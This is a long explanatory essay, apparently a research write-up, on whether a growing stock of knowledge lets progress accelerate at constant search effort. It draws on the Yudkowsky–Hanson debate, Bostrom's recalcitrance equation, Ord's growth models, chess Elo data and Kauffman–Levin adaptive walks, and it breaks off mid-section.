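# Accelerating progress at constant search effort: how accumulated knowledge can make further improvement easier

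## What does the argument claim, and what does it hold constant?

Progress in a field can speed up because people search harder for improvements, for instance by adding researchers, or because improvements become easier to find, so that the same amount of searching turns up more of them. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, argued that a growing stock of genes or knowledge can make improvements easier to find. Each addition can open up chances for further additions, so progress accelerates even though search effort stays constant. He made the argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI might improve itself, but it applies to search in general, including the evolution of bacteria and the work of bakers.

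Every Sunday, a baker bakes a loaf with one change to her recipe, and she keeps the change if the bread is better. This is a search, a process that tries out designs and keeps the good ones. The search landscape is all the recipes she could bake, how good each one is, and which small changes lead from one to another. Her search effort is how many loaves she bakes per week and how skillfully she picks the changes. Her stock is what she has found and kept so far. The slope is how easily she can find a better recipe close to her current one, and how much better it would be.

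Suppose her effort never changes, so she still bakes one loaf a week and guesses no better than before. Her bread may still improve faster in the third year than in the first. Once she has a sourdough starter, she can try feeding schedules and long cold rises that made no sense earlier, and more of her attempts produce a better loaf. But progress may instead slow down, because she fixed the salt and the oven temperature in the first month and the remaining improvements are all harder. Economists call this fishing out. Both outcomes are plausible, and the bread example can't show which of them fits evolution or technology.

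### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Life's Story Continues*, broke the speed of progress, which he called "optimization velocity", into three factors: slope, resources and efficiency. The slope is how easy the available improvements are to reach and how large they are, which he compared to how low fruit hangs and how big it is. Resources are things like the number of individuals in a breeding population or the computing power available to a fixed program. Efficiency is a curve that relates the quantity of resources to the amount of searching they produce, and it depends on how the searcher is built. Resources and efficiency together determine search effort, so constant effort means that both are fixed and only the slope can change.

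In a small population, not every possible mutation turns up in each generation, so a larger population finds a given one sooner. If the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution (many small ones, few large ones), he expected the speed of evolution to grow with the logarithm of population size until the population explores its whole neighbourhood thoroughly. Each tenfold increase in population would then add the same amount of speed. He admitted that he was eyeballing this and had not done the maths.

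Then he held the population constant. Suppose every good design has better designs near it, and the quality of its neighbours always varies as widely as it did around the last design. Improvement then accumulates at a steady rate, at least until it reaches the limit on how much genetic information selection can maintain against mutation. This is the baseline for the whole argument. With constant effort, progress accelerates only if the quality of neighbouring designs varies more widely as designs improve.

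Yudkowsky wrote that exponential acceleration is possible if having more knowledge or more genes brings more opportunities to make good improvements to them. In that case, "the neighborhood gets higher-sloped as you climb it". This conditional claim is hard to dispute as a statement of what could happen, since anyone can draw a landscape with this property.

Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim five months earlier, in a June 2008 post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He wrote that throughout Earth's history, searchers have worked at a constant rate but turned out products at an accelerating rate, because innovations open the way to other innovations. He compared this to leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to even better ones while the jumper's legs stay the same. This is a historical claim, so it requires that search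 effort was roughly constant and that progress accelerated, but Yudkowsky measured neither.

The underlying idea dates back to at least 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions multiply as the material available to invent from grows. Yudkowsky's three factors let us identify what stays fixed while this happens.

### Falling up the stairs

Three days after *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky described the idea more vividly in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). By a cascade he means one thing leading to another. His main example is the split between humans and chimpanzees. Modelling other apes may have led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, which gave rise to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. He called this an unoriginal guess and did not insist on the order. His point was that humans got ahead through a series of improvements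 rather than a single one, each within easy reach of the one before, while natural selection continued at its usual pace. He wrote, "Walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs," meaning that someone who falls up one stair is more likely to fall up the next.

From a distance, a cascade looks like a sudden jump, and an observer might conclude that the search had intensified even if it had not. Chimpanzees descend from the same ancestors as humans, but in Yudkowsky's account the cascade never started in their line, so steady effort can lead to a burst of progress in one lineage and little progress for a long time in another. He conceded that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult, and that he had a sample of one for the step from primate to human intelligence. The effort may not have been steady either. By 2013, in the outline of his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,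 he wrote that selection pressures were probably increasing over the course of hominid history.

Yudkowsky's other example is farming. Settled farming led to repeatable trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Surpluses and cities also allowed some people to spend their whole lives on one subject. The example shows how one advance can lead to another, but it doesn't hold effort constant, because farming supported roughly a hundred times as many people. Yudkowsky doubted that they did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones, but they surely did more than before, and the specialists among them did it full time.

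Yudkowsky distinguished cascades from cycles, in which a process's output feeds back into it in the same way each time. His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and the multiplication factor k is the average number of further splittings each one causes. The reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes at a k of 1.0006, and it would have died away at 0.9994. Fermi could calculate k in advance because all fissions are much alike. Discoveries are all different, and Yudkowsky pointed out how hard it is to find a common unit for measuring them. So there is no easy way to determine the most useful number, which is how many new improvements the average improvement makes available.

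### Hanson's objection

The constant-effort claim came out of a partial misunderstanding. In June 2008 Yudkowsky had distinguished between the "object level", which is what a search produces, and the "meta level", which is the process that does the searching. A better amoeba belongs to the object level, while sex belongs to the meta level because it changed how natural selection works, letting organisms recombine their genes as well as mutate them. He wrote that such changes are rare, and that when one occurs "everything proceeds faster from there".

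Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read this as a theory of history and called it "meta-level determinism". On his reading, Yudkowsky ranked the causes of faster growth. The dominant search process itself (natural selection, brains with culture, perhaps one day AI) came first, followed by improvements to that process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, and last by ordinary innovations that open a path for others. This was a plausible reading of what Yudkowsky had written.

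Hanson also checked its predictions. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, filamentous bacteria 3.5 billion, single-celled organisms with complex cells 1.8 billion, ones that reproduced sexually 1.1 billion, and animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five changed the search process itself. In the human record he counted three great accelerations, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He found that the growth rate jumped by a similar amount each time, although the ranking implied that the first jump should be much larger than the others. He also did not believe that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote was of little help to farmers.

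Hanson argued that people became more skilled at managing plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the land near one place. In this explanation of farming, the stock of knowledge grows until a much better way of life becomes possible. He guessed that industry came from networks of science-like specialists, which could form only after the economy had reached a critical scale and density. That explanation has more to do with who is searching and how. The two men were closer on the role of accumulated knowledge than their quarrel suggests.

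Yudkowsky replied in *Life's Story Continues* that his view was not that simple. He wrote that changes to the search process are rare, so most of the historical record reflects the landscape, and an innovation can be huge without changing the search process. The remark about genes and knowledge comes from this passage. He then gave what he called his thesis, that if this is what happens without recursion, one should imagine what happens with it. Recursion means that the thing being improved is the searcher itself. The constant-effort claim was a baseline for a larger argument about AI, which probably explains why he gave it only a few sentences and no data.

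Hanson agreed in a comment that the "oomph" of an innovation depends on a lot more than whether it is meta, including how much new search space it opens. But he rightly kept his main complaint that if past accelerations do not line up with changes to the search process, there is little reason to expect a future change of that kind to cause one. He also said that he could not imagine having much confidence in abstractions with no data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how much stress one wants to put on them, and that a rough question needs only a rough fit. That is fair for some questions, but the claim that progress sped up while effort stayed the same needs data on both effort and progress.

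Hanson disagreed more directly about the slope in a post the next day, which he and Yudkowsky also reprinted. He was describing a future economy of emulated human brains, and he expected that "as usual the easy wins will be grabbed first", leaving harder problems for later. He allowed that such a society might solve them anyway, since it would be enormously rich. In that case, progress would continue because growing wealth pays for more searching, even as the slope gets worse.

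### Three ways for progress to feed on itself

The baker's past improvements can speed up later ones in three ways. Her better bread may open up recipes that were out of reach before, so that the same Sunday's work yields more. It may also sell, so that she can hire two assistants and test three loaves a week. Or she may learn so much about fermentation that she chooses her experiments better. Only the first can produce acceleration at constant effort, because the second adds searchers and the third makes the searcher better.

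These changes tend to happen together, and a growth curve alone does not separate their effects. Farming, for example, improved the stock of knowledge, multiplied the searchers and freed some of them to specialise. But a better design can also shrink the population that searches for the next improvement. Yudkowsky imagines such a case in another of the posts that he and Hanson collected. A new breed of wolf spends 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. It displaces the old breed, but the same prey may now support fewer wolves.

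Most people who now talk of an "intelligence explosion" have in mind one driven by better searchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that do AI research could set one off with a constant amount of computer hardware. This differs from the constant-effort case because search effort rises as the systems running on that hardware get better at research.

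Yudkowsky's clearest attempt to isolate one of these links is a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A commenter had said that chip engineers already use computers to design better computers, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, must already be self-reinforcing. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers were given computers from 2018, sealed so that they supplied computing power but none of 2018's knowledge, or if the engineers had to use computers from 1998. He guessed that little would change in either case, because computing power was not what limited their work. A doubling might take seventeen months with the faster computers, or nineteen with the slower ones, instead of eighteen.

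One reader disagreed sharply, writing that modern chips are so complex that engineers have to design and simulate them on computers, and that no machine from 1998 could simulate the largest research chips. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines together and pay somewhat more for computing. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. He also said that he did not work at Intel, and nobody in the exchange gave figures to support the guess of a month either way.

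The experiment usefully varies the searcher's tools while holding the stock of knowledge fixed. If he guessed right, better computers did little to make chip designers faster, and the steady pace of Moore's law had some other cause, such as more money and engineers or a favourable slope. Testing the slope would require the opposite box, with the textbooks and design manuals of 2018 but none of its machines. The engineers would advance at once by reading about improvements already made. They would then have to improve on 2018 by their own efforts, and the test would be whether the same team, working the same hours, found the next improvement sooner than it used to.

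The same post contains a warning that one-off gains don't compound. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. His total earnings still rise in a straight line, though a slightly steeper one. To get compound growth, he has to keep reinvesting the payments. Similarly, if a discovery makes every later improvement a little easier to find and nothing further happens, progress settles at a faster constant pace. Progress keeps accelerating only if each batch of improvements makes the next one easier. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, evidently Hanson, added that a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth.

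### Where the distinction blurs

Some inventions are hard to classify as changes to the slope or to the search process. A cell membrane ties a set of genes or chemicals to a common fate, so each keeps the benefit of its own work, which makes specialisation possible. In June 2008 Yudkowsky listed cells and DNA with sex as rare inventions that changed the search process. By November he thought cells were mostly a matter of slope, and that whether they also changed the process was a matter of taste. DNA is even harder to classify, and in *Life's Story Continues* he wrote, "Whee, our abstractions are already breaking down." DNA changed the slope by opening up a vast range of new designs, because the molecule that stores a pattern no longer also has to do the cell's work. It also changed the search process, because it copies information more faithfully and so raises the amount that evolution can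 store.

The landscape and the searcher are harder to separate in human research than in biology. Mutations do not become better guesses merely because a genome has grown, so in biology one can usually treat the two separately. People search near good ideas, and what they know shapes where they look. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Calculus is part of the stock of knowledge, but it also helps a physicist choose better things to try, so it could equally be counted as an improvement in the searcher. Anyone who measures human effort by counting researchers will therefore attribute to the slope some of what is an improvement in skill.

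Software tools are also a borderline case, since a program can be both a product of engineering and a part of how engineers work. Yudkowsky treated them as a matter of degree. A compiler that optimises its own code speeds itself up once and then stops, like the man with his single bond. Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, wanted to make tools that would help make better tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky judged that the gains produced too little further speed to keep the process going, and he called Engelbart "not recursive enough". Hanson reasonably objected that this made no sense if recursion was a yes-or-no property, as Yudkowsky's formal definition seemed to make it. If tools count by degree, then holding the searcher constant is also a matter of degree.

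### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the relation between effort and slope into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version that Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, sets out, it reads

dI/dt = A · O / R(I)

Here, I is the intelligence of the system that someone is trying to improve, and dI/dt is its rate of increase. O is the optimisation power, or search effort, that goes into improving the system, and A is a constant. R is recalcitrance, the work needed to raise I by one more unit. High recalcitrance corresponds to a shallow slope.

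With O fixed, the rate of progress depends only on R. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises linearly, as in Yudkowsky's baseline. If each unit of intelligence takes more work to add than the last, progress slows. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, progress accelerates, which is the constant-effort claim. Hoffman works through the case where R equals 1/I, so the equation becomes dI/dt = A · O · I and intelligence doubles at equal intervals. He describes this as a fixed team of researchers improving a system on a constant budget.

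If the system does the work of improving itself, its own intelligence takes the place of O. With recalcitrance held constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = (A/R) · I, and the system again doubles in equal intervals. The same growth curve can therefore come from a fixed team working on a problem that keeps getting easier, or from a searcher that keeps getting smarter while the problem stays equally hard. Telling the two apart requires a separate record of the effort. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, given in a footnote, was Moore's law. He noted that the resources going into chip development and manufacture had been growing throughout, so the effort was not fixed, even though the steady doubling resembles the progress of Hoffman's fixed team.

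## What counts as acceleration when effort is constant?

Suppose a fixed team of researchers works the same hours every year. How fast its stock of knowledge grows then depends on how the existing stock affects the search for the next addition. Economists usually write this relation as a power law:

dA/dt = c·A^φ

A is the size of the stock, and dA/dt is the amount the team adds per year. The constant c covers everything about the team that stays fixed, such as its size and skill. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the stock affects the pace of progress. Doubling the stock multiplies the pace by 2^φ, so the pace doubles if φ is 1, rises by 41% if φ is 0.5, stays the same if φ is 0, and halves if φ is −1. New knowledge creates openings but also uses up easy finds, and φ measures the net effect.

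Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the economist Charles Jones built a 1995 theory of economic growth around the same equation, with an extra factor for the number of researchers. When that number is constant, only the power of A can change the pace.

### Solving the equation

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow A^(1−φ) instead of A. By the chain rule, its rate of change is (1−φ)·A^(−φ) times dA/dt. Put c·A^φ in place of dA/dt and the powers of A cancel, which leaves (1−φ)·c. That is a constant, so A^(1−φ) changes by the same amount every year:

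A^(1−φ) = A0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·c·t

A0 is the starting stock and t is the number of years. If φ = 0.5, A0 = 1 and c = 0.1, the formula becomes √A = 1 + 0.05·t. After ten years, √A is 1.5 and A is 2.25.

If φ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 = 1, because any number to the power 0 is 1, so we use the logarithm of A instead. Its rate of change is dA/dt divided by A, which is c, so ln A = ln A0 + c·t. Taking the exponential of both sides gives exponential growth, A = A0·e^(c·t).

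If φ is above 1, the exponent 1−φ is negative, so A^(1−φ) shrinks as A grows. It falls linearly over time and reaches zero at the finite time t = A0^(1−φ) / ((φ−1)·c), when A becomes infinite.

The table compares five values of φ, again with A0 = 1 and c = 0.1. All five stocks initially grow by 0.1 a year.

| φ | A at t = 10 | A at t = 20 | Gain, years 0–10 | Gain, years 10–20 | Growth, years 0–10 | Growth, years 10–20 |
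|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 73% | 29% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 125% | 78% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.72 | 4.67 | 172% | 172% |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | 3 | infinite | 300% | infinite |

With φ = −1, the fishing-out effect dominates and progress slows. With φ = 0, the stock grows by the same amount each year. This matches Yudkowsky's baseline, in which every good design has equally good neighbours, and Bostrom's equation when effort and recalcitrance are both constant. With φ = 0.5, the team adds more in the second decade than in the first, but the stock's percentage growth falls. Percentage growth stays constant only at φ = 1. With φ = 1.5, the stock reaches 16 in year 15, 100 in year 18 and 400 in year 19, and the formula gives infinity in year 20.

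After ten years, the rows for 0 and 0.5 differ by only an eighth (2 against 2.25), so it would be hard to tell steady progress from accelerating progress with a single decade of rough data.

### Three meanings of "accelerating"

People call progress accelerating when yearly gains rise, which only requires φ above 0. They also use the word for exponential growth, where the stock of knowledge grows by a constant percentage and φ has to be 1. Sometimes they mean that the percentage itself rises, which requires φ above 1. Each sense requires stronger feedback than the one before, so evidence that yearly gains are rising is not by itself evidence of exponential growth.

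The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), makes this distinction between absolute growth, the amount added, and relative growth, the percentage increase. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and he adds that it can be quite slow. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes twenty. That is why most writers on an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, the kind that φ = 1.5 gives, in which the percentage growth rate rises and the quantity approaches infinity at a fixed date. In Bostrom's hyperbolic example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says these are strong assumptions that need a correspondingly strong argument, which seems right.

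It is unclear which kind of acceleration Yudkowsky meant. In *Life's Story Continues* he wrote that one can get "exponential acceleration without anything meta", meaning without any change to the search process. Taken literally, this implies φ = 1, so doubling the stock of knowledge would double the improvement per year from the same effort. But his reason, that a larger stock brings more opportunities, is consistent with any φ above 0. With φ = 0.1, doubling the stock speeds up progress by only 7%, and growth is slower than exponential.

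In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer scientist Ed Felten considered even weaker feedback, where machines improve at a rate that depends on the logarithm of their intelligence. Their intelligence would grow roughly as T·log T, where T is time. He described this growth as barely more than linear. The yearly gains would still rise forever, so this counts as acceleration by the weakest definition.

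Economists cause a similar confusion in the opposite direction. Jones wrote the exponent as 1−β and treated any β above 0 as fishing out. A field with φ = 0.5 has β = 0.5, so it counts as fished out in his theory, even though a fixed team in that field adds more to the stock each year than the year before. An economist who says ideas are getting harder to find may mean only that percentage growth per researcher is falling, which is compatible with the weakest form of Yudkowsky's claim.

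In 2013, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposed that people should next formalise their return-on-investment curves, so that historical observations could count against them. The growth equation is one such curve. Estimates of its parameter φ exist for the economy and for AI research, but they mean little unless A is defined.

### The choice of units

In the solution above, either a power of the stock A or its logarithm changes linearly over time, whatever the value of φ. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

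Suppose telescope makers widen their largest mirror by ten centimetres every year. Measured by width, their progress is steady. But the light a mirror collects grows with the square of its width, so measured by light collected, the yearly gains rise. φ is 0 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. Raising a scale to any positive power leaves φ on the same side of 1, so this kind of rescaling can change whether yearly gains rise or fall, but not whether percentage growth rises or falls.

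A logarithm changes more, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ord's example is chess. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the points in their games. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with some constants to set the scale, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.8 to 1, so every 100 rating points multiply a player's strength by about 1.8.

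Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and found a remarkably straight line, rising by about 50 points a year. Measured by strength rather than rating, the same programs improved by about a third every year, or roughly eighteenfold per decade. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress is better described as linear or exponential. In either case, we could not estimate φ at constant effort from the chess record, because the computers that ran the programs got exponentially faster over the same period.

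Readers raised this problem with Felten, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that exponentiating Elo ratings gives an equally valid system with identical predictions, which he called ExpElo. He still thought Elo was the natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate began and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide. This is weak support, because evenly spaced classes are convenient for sorting human players but don't show that the step from 1,400 to 1,600 is as large an improvement as the step from 3,200 to 3,400.

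The commenter Sami Liedes went further and argued that chess only lets us rank players, so any number we attach to the ranks is arbitrary. Felten thought Liedes was arguably right about chess, but he believed other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

Error rates have the same problem, as Felten's chess example shows. A player who errs on 1% of moves plays about half of her fifty-move games perfectly. She therefore scores at least 25% against a flawless opponent, which puts her rating at most 200 points below the opponent's. This means ratings must have a maximum, and Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put it at around 3,600. If a program's error rate halves every year, its rating levels off below that maximum and its error rate drops by less each year, but the average number of moves between its errors doubles every year without limit.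 The same improvement can be described as stalling by the first two measures or as exponential growth by the third.

Yudkowsky measures optimisation on a logarithmic scale. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), written less than a month before *Life's Story Continues*, he proposed counting how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the search achieved. If one in 1,024 is, the search has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2^10. If only about one in a million is, it has exerted 20. He used the logarithm because the fractions are often so small that the plain numbers are unwieldy. If the baseline of steady progress in *Life's Story Continues* is in bits, it is already exponential growth in rarity. At one bit a month, for example, the fraction of possible designs at least as good as the current one halves every month.

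A reader complained that this measure leaves out the number of trials the search needed. That omission helps in testing the constant-effort claim, because effort and results should be recorded separately. The bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to be able to calculate the measure for most real problems.

To get around the problem, we need a unit chosen for reasons unrelated to the growth curve. A plant breeder can measure progress in tonnes of wheat per hectare, because a tonne feeds about the same number of people whenever it was grown. We can then ask whether a fixed team of breeders adds more tonnes each year than it used to. The answer applies only to tonnes, though. Felten pointed out that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier, so φ for transistors may be quite different from φ for what people do with them.

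Hit rates depend less on the scale. If the baker used to find a better recipe on one Sunday in ten and now finds one on one Sunday in five, that holds under any scoring system that ranks the loaves in the same order. But she still needs a scale to tell whether the new improvements are as large as the old ones. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty about discoveries in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

### Can progress become infinite?

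The last row of the table reaches infinity in year 20, which no real stock of knowledge will do. Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone working on such models believes they will hold that long, and he compares them to exponential models of population growth, which also fit for a while and then fail. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 paper calculated that continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

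Growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity in finite time, although in the power law it does for every φ above 1. Felten had already noted this in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and Ord works out where the boundary lies. If the pace is a function f(A) of the stock, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time to reach infinity is the sum of these small times, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity. If the integral is finite, the stock becomes infinite at a definite date.

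For f(A) = A·log A, the sum is infinite. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. With c = 0.1 and a starting stock of 2, A reaches about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and 1.1 million after thirty. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every date. Ord concedes that the gap between exponential growth and infinity in finite time is narrow when the pace is a smooth function of the stock, and that a bit of fishing out could easily push growth below it.

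Rising percentage growth alone doesn't show whether a stock will become infinite in finite time. A stock that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, never does. The outcome depends on how f(A) behaves at stocks far larger than any yet observed, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it.

Taking logarithms does not change whether a stock reaches infinity, because if A grows without limit by some date, log A does too. Other changes of scale can change this. In Ord's example, a machine becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, when its average time between failures goes to infinity but its success rate only reaches 100%. He compares this to the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations gave infinite values that physicists later traced to his choice of coordinates.

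Ord's most useful result for constant effort is that the total improvement by any given date is finite, however strong the feedback, if every feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time. In each loop, someone finds an improvement, puts it to use, and only then looks for the next one with its help. Only finitely many loops fit in before the date, and each adds a finite amount. A differential equation leaves out this delay by assuming that each improvement starts helping the search immediately.

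For progress to reach infinity in a finite time, the loops have to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into that time. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they all finish within four years. The gain per loop then hardly matters, because adding the same amount each time is enough. But loops that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real loop could become arbitrarily short.

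The baker's loop can't shrink, because she bakes one loaf a week. In twenty years she makes about a thousand attempts, and no single one can make her bread infinitely good. If constant effort means a fixed number of attempts per year, progress can't become infinite by any date, whatever φ is, but it can still grow faster than exponentially. For example, if the team in the table's last row can use its new knowledge only once a year, its stock is about 53 in year 20 instead of infinite. By then it is growing by 73% a year, and it reaches about 5,900 in year 25.

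## Why would a larger stock of knowledge make the next improvement easier?

The growth equation takes φ as given, so it doesn't explain why a larger stock should speed up a search, and the simplest models of search imply the opposite. Suppose the baker stops making small changes and instead bakes a random recipe every Sunday, keeping it only if it beats her best so far. On the hundredth Sunday, the new loaf has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best yet, because each of the hundred loaves is equally likely to be the best. On the thousandth Sunday, the chance is 1 in 1,000. She can expect about six improvements in the first ten years and less than one in the next ten.

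### A climb that slows down

Small changes don't solve the problem if quality varies at random from one design to the next. In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) worked out how evolution by single mutations would proceed when quality varies this way. Half of all designs are better than a middling one, so a searcher who starts there needs about two attempts to find a better design one change away. On average, that design ranks halfway between the starting design and the best, so only a quarter of the designs one change away from it are better. The next improvement takes about four attempts, then eight, then sixteen. Ten improvements take about 2,000 attempts in total, and twenty take about two million.

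This slowdown is too severe for any value of φ, however negative, to describe. With φ = −1, the pace halves each time the stock doubles, but here it halves with every improvement. The calculation even slightly overstates progress, because it treats every improvement as an average one, when some are large leaps that leave little room above them. The exact result is the same as the baker's, with each doubling of the total number of attempts yielding about 0.7 improvements instead of one.

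A searcher who makes only small changes also gets stuck. Each design has a limited number of neighbours, and the searcher eventually reaches a local optimum, a design better than all its neighbours. On a random landscape this happens quickly. A chain of ten amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has 190 neighbours that differ from it in one amino acid. Even from the worst possible start, the climb lasts no more than seven or eight steps on average. A chain of a hundred has 1,900 neighbours, but the average climb lasts only about eleven steps.

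Most real landscapes are smoother than this, as Kauffman and Levin acknowledged. Bread with one more gram of salt tastes much like the old bread, so good recipes tend to have good neighbours and a climb can go further. But they argued that the random case still applies to large changes. A walker in the Alps stays at about the same height after one metre but could be at almost any height after fifty kilometres. They simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes, rewired half the connections in each generation, and found that the waits between improvements lengthened as predicted. They expected better neighbours to become scarce for small steps on many smoother landscapes too, though they had no general theory for that case.

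All of this assumes that the landscape and the kinds of change the searcher can make stay fixed. For progress to speed up at constant effort, the growing stock of knowledge has to alter at least one of them. It can do this in several ways, some of which only prevent a slowdown.

### Parts that stay finished

The most obvious benefit of a stock of knowledge is that nobody has to redo finished work. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches of about 1,000 parts and stop work whenever a customer phones. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to begin again. Hora builds assemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work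 on the current assembly.

Suppose each attempt to add a part has a 1% chance of interruption, which also undoes the assembly. Let q = 0.99 be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and E(n) the average number of attempts it takes to put n parts together. The maker first has to reach n−1 parts and then make one more attempt. If that attempt fails, he is back at the beginning and needs E(n) attempts again:

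E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + (1−q)·E(n)

With E(0) = 0, the solution is

E(n) = (q^(−n) − 1) / (1 − q)

This is about 2.3 million attempts for 1,000 parts, but only 10.6 for ten parts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,170 attempts. Tempus therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long.

Simon put the ratio at about 4,000. According to a set of reading questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out that his calculation was wrong, though his intuition was off by only a factor of two. Simon counted about five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts at an assembly, which is what an interrupted attempt takes. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those take ten parts' work.

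Tempus's work gets harder with every part he adds, because he has more to lose. Hora avoids this, but his last assembly still takes as long as his first. The same is true of Simon's other example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief needs about 500, because each dial takes around fifty. The tenth dial still takes as many tries as the first, on average. In the growth equation, saving finished parts can raise φ from a negative value to about 0.

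Simon also made the stronger claim that if each level of assembly takes about the same time, the time to build something with n parts depends on the number of levels, which grows only with the logarithm of n. This would be true if many assemblies formed side by side, as molecules do, or if a searcher could copy a finished assembly without effort, but it isn't true of a single watchmaker, who has to build every small assembly himself.

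Knowledge can be reused, so nobody has to invent the same gear twice. Suppose Hora can copy a ten-part module as often as he likes once he has worked it out. He reaches ten parts after 10.6 attempts, a hundred after 21 and a thousand after 32, so the number of parts now grows exponentially at constant effort. This depends on the strong assumption that the same module is useful throughout the watch. A watch with ten times as many parts also isn't necessarily ten times better.

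### More things to change

A new component can also be something new to improve. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, one copy can keep its original function while the other changes. Humans can tell red from green because of such an accident. A distant ancestor had a single gene for the eye pigment that responds to longer wavelengths. After that gene was duplicated, the two copies accumulated different mutations, and they now produce two pigments, one of which responds best to redder light than the other.

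Longer genomes have more neighbours, since every added position is another place where a mutation can occur. But when a searcher has a fixed number of attempts, the share of possible changes that are good matters more than how many there are. If the baker adds a filling to her bread, she has more things to vary, yet she still bakes one loaf a week.

The filling may still help, because she has spent years perfecting the dough and has never adjusted the filling. Suppose one in a hundred changes to the dough still improves the bread, while half of all changes to the filling do. If she divides her Sundays equally between them, about one loaf in four is an improvement, and her hit rate is about 25 times higher than before. Eventually she uses up most of the possible improvements to the filling too, so a single new component gives her a burst of progress followed by another slowdown. If new components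 arrive at a steady rate, they might keep the hit rate level. For the hit rate to keep rising, components have to arrive ever faster, or each has to offer more room for improvement than the last.

New parts also interfere with old ones. A sweet filling may need a less sour dough, so the baker has to compromise on both. Kauffman and Levin found that for a wide class of systems this gets worse as complexity increases. The more parts a design has, the closer the best designs within reach are to the average of all possible designs. New parts are therefore most useful when they don't depend much on the rest, as with a spare gene or one of Hora's assemblies.

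### Bringing distant designs closer

A design's neighbours depend on the changes a searcher can make. Kauffman and Levin's example is a salesman who wants the shortest route through several cities. If he switches from swapping two cities at a time to moving four at once, the possible routes and their lengths stay the same, but each route has different neighbours. A good route that took several swaps to reach may now be one move away.

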